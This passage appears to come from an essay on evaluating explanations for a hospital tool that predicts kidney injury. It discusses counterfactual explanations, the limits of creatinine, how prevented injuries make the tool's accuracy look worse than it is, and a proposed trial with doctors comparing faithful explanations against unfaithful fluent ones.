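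Mattioli and Pelillo also want explanations to support intervention, and they prefer methods that show what would have changed the model's answer. For example, the tool might report that the predicted risk would be 12 percent instead of 30 percent if the patient were not taking ibuprofen. This comparison describes the model, so the doctor can use it to judge what stopping the drug would achieve only if the model has captured the drug's causal effect. The antibiotic table shows how easily a model can fail to do so.

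Creatinine is a poor guide to kidney function in some patients, because people with very little muscle produce less of it and dialysis removes it from the blood. If the designers haven't tested the tool on such patients, it should prominently display that fact or give no risk estimate. Jacovi and Miller support this approach with their argument that knowing a model's pattern of errors can be more useful than knowing its overall accuracy. Several doctors in Han's study also asked to see a model's confidence in its prediction.

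Telling doctors how their patients fared after a warning is hard to do accurately, because a good warning can prevent the injury it predicts. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with warnings would develop an injury without treatment, and that doctors prevent half of these. The records will show only 30 injuries, so the tool will seem to be right 30 percent of the time instead of 60. Doctors who see that figure may start to ignore the tool. The hospital could first record the tool's warnings for several months without displaying them, and then show doctors what happened to those patients.

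The final test should include the kidney specialists and ward doctors who will use the tool, since results from online volunteers may not apply to them. The hospital could give them past cases with a mixture of right and wrong warnings, so that no patient is at risk. A random half would see explanations that reflect the model behind the warnings, and the rest would see fluent medical reasons written by a language model without access to that model. The hospital would compare how many right and wrong warnings each group followed. If the two groups did equally well, the faithful explanations would not be helping doctors judge the warnings, even if the doctors liked them.
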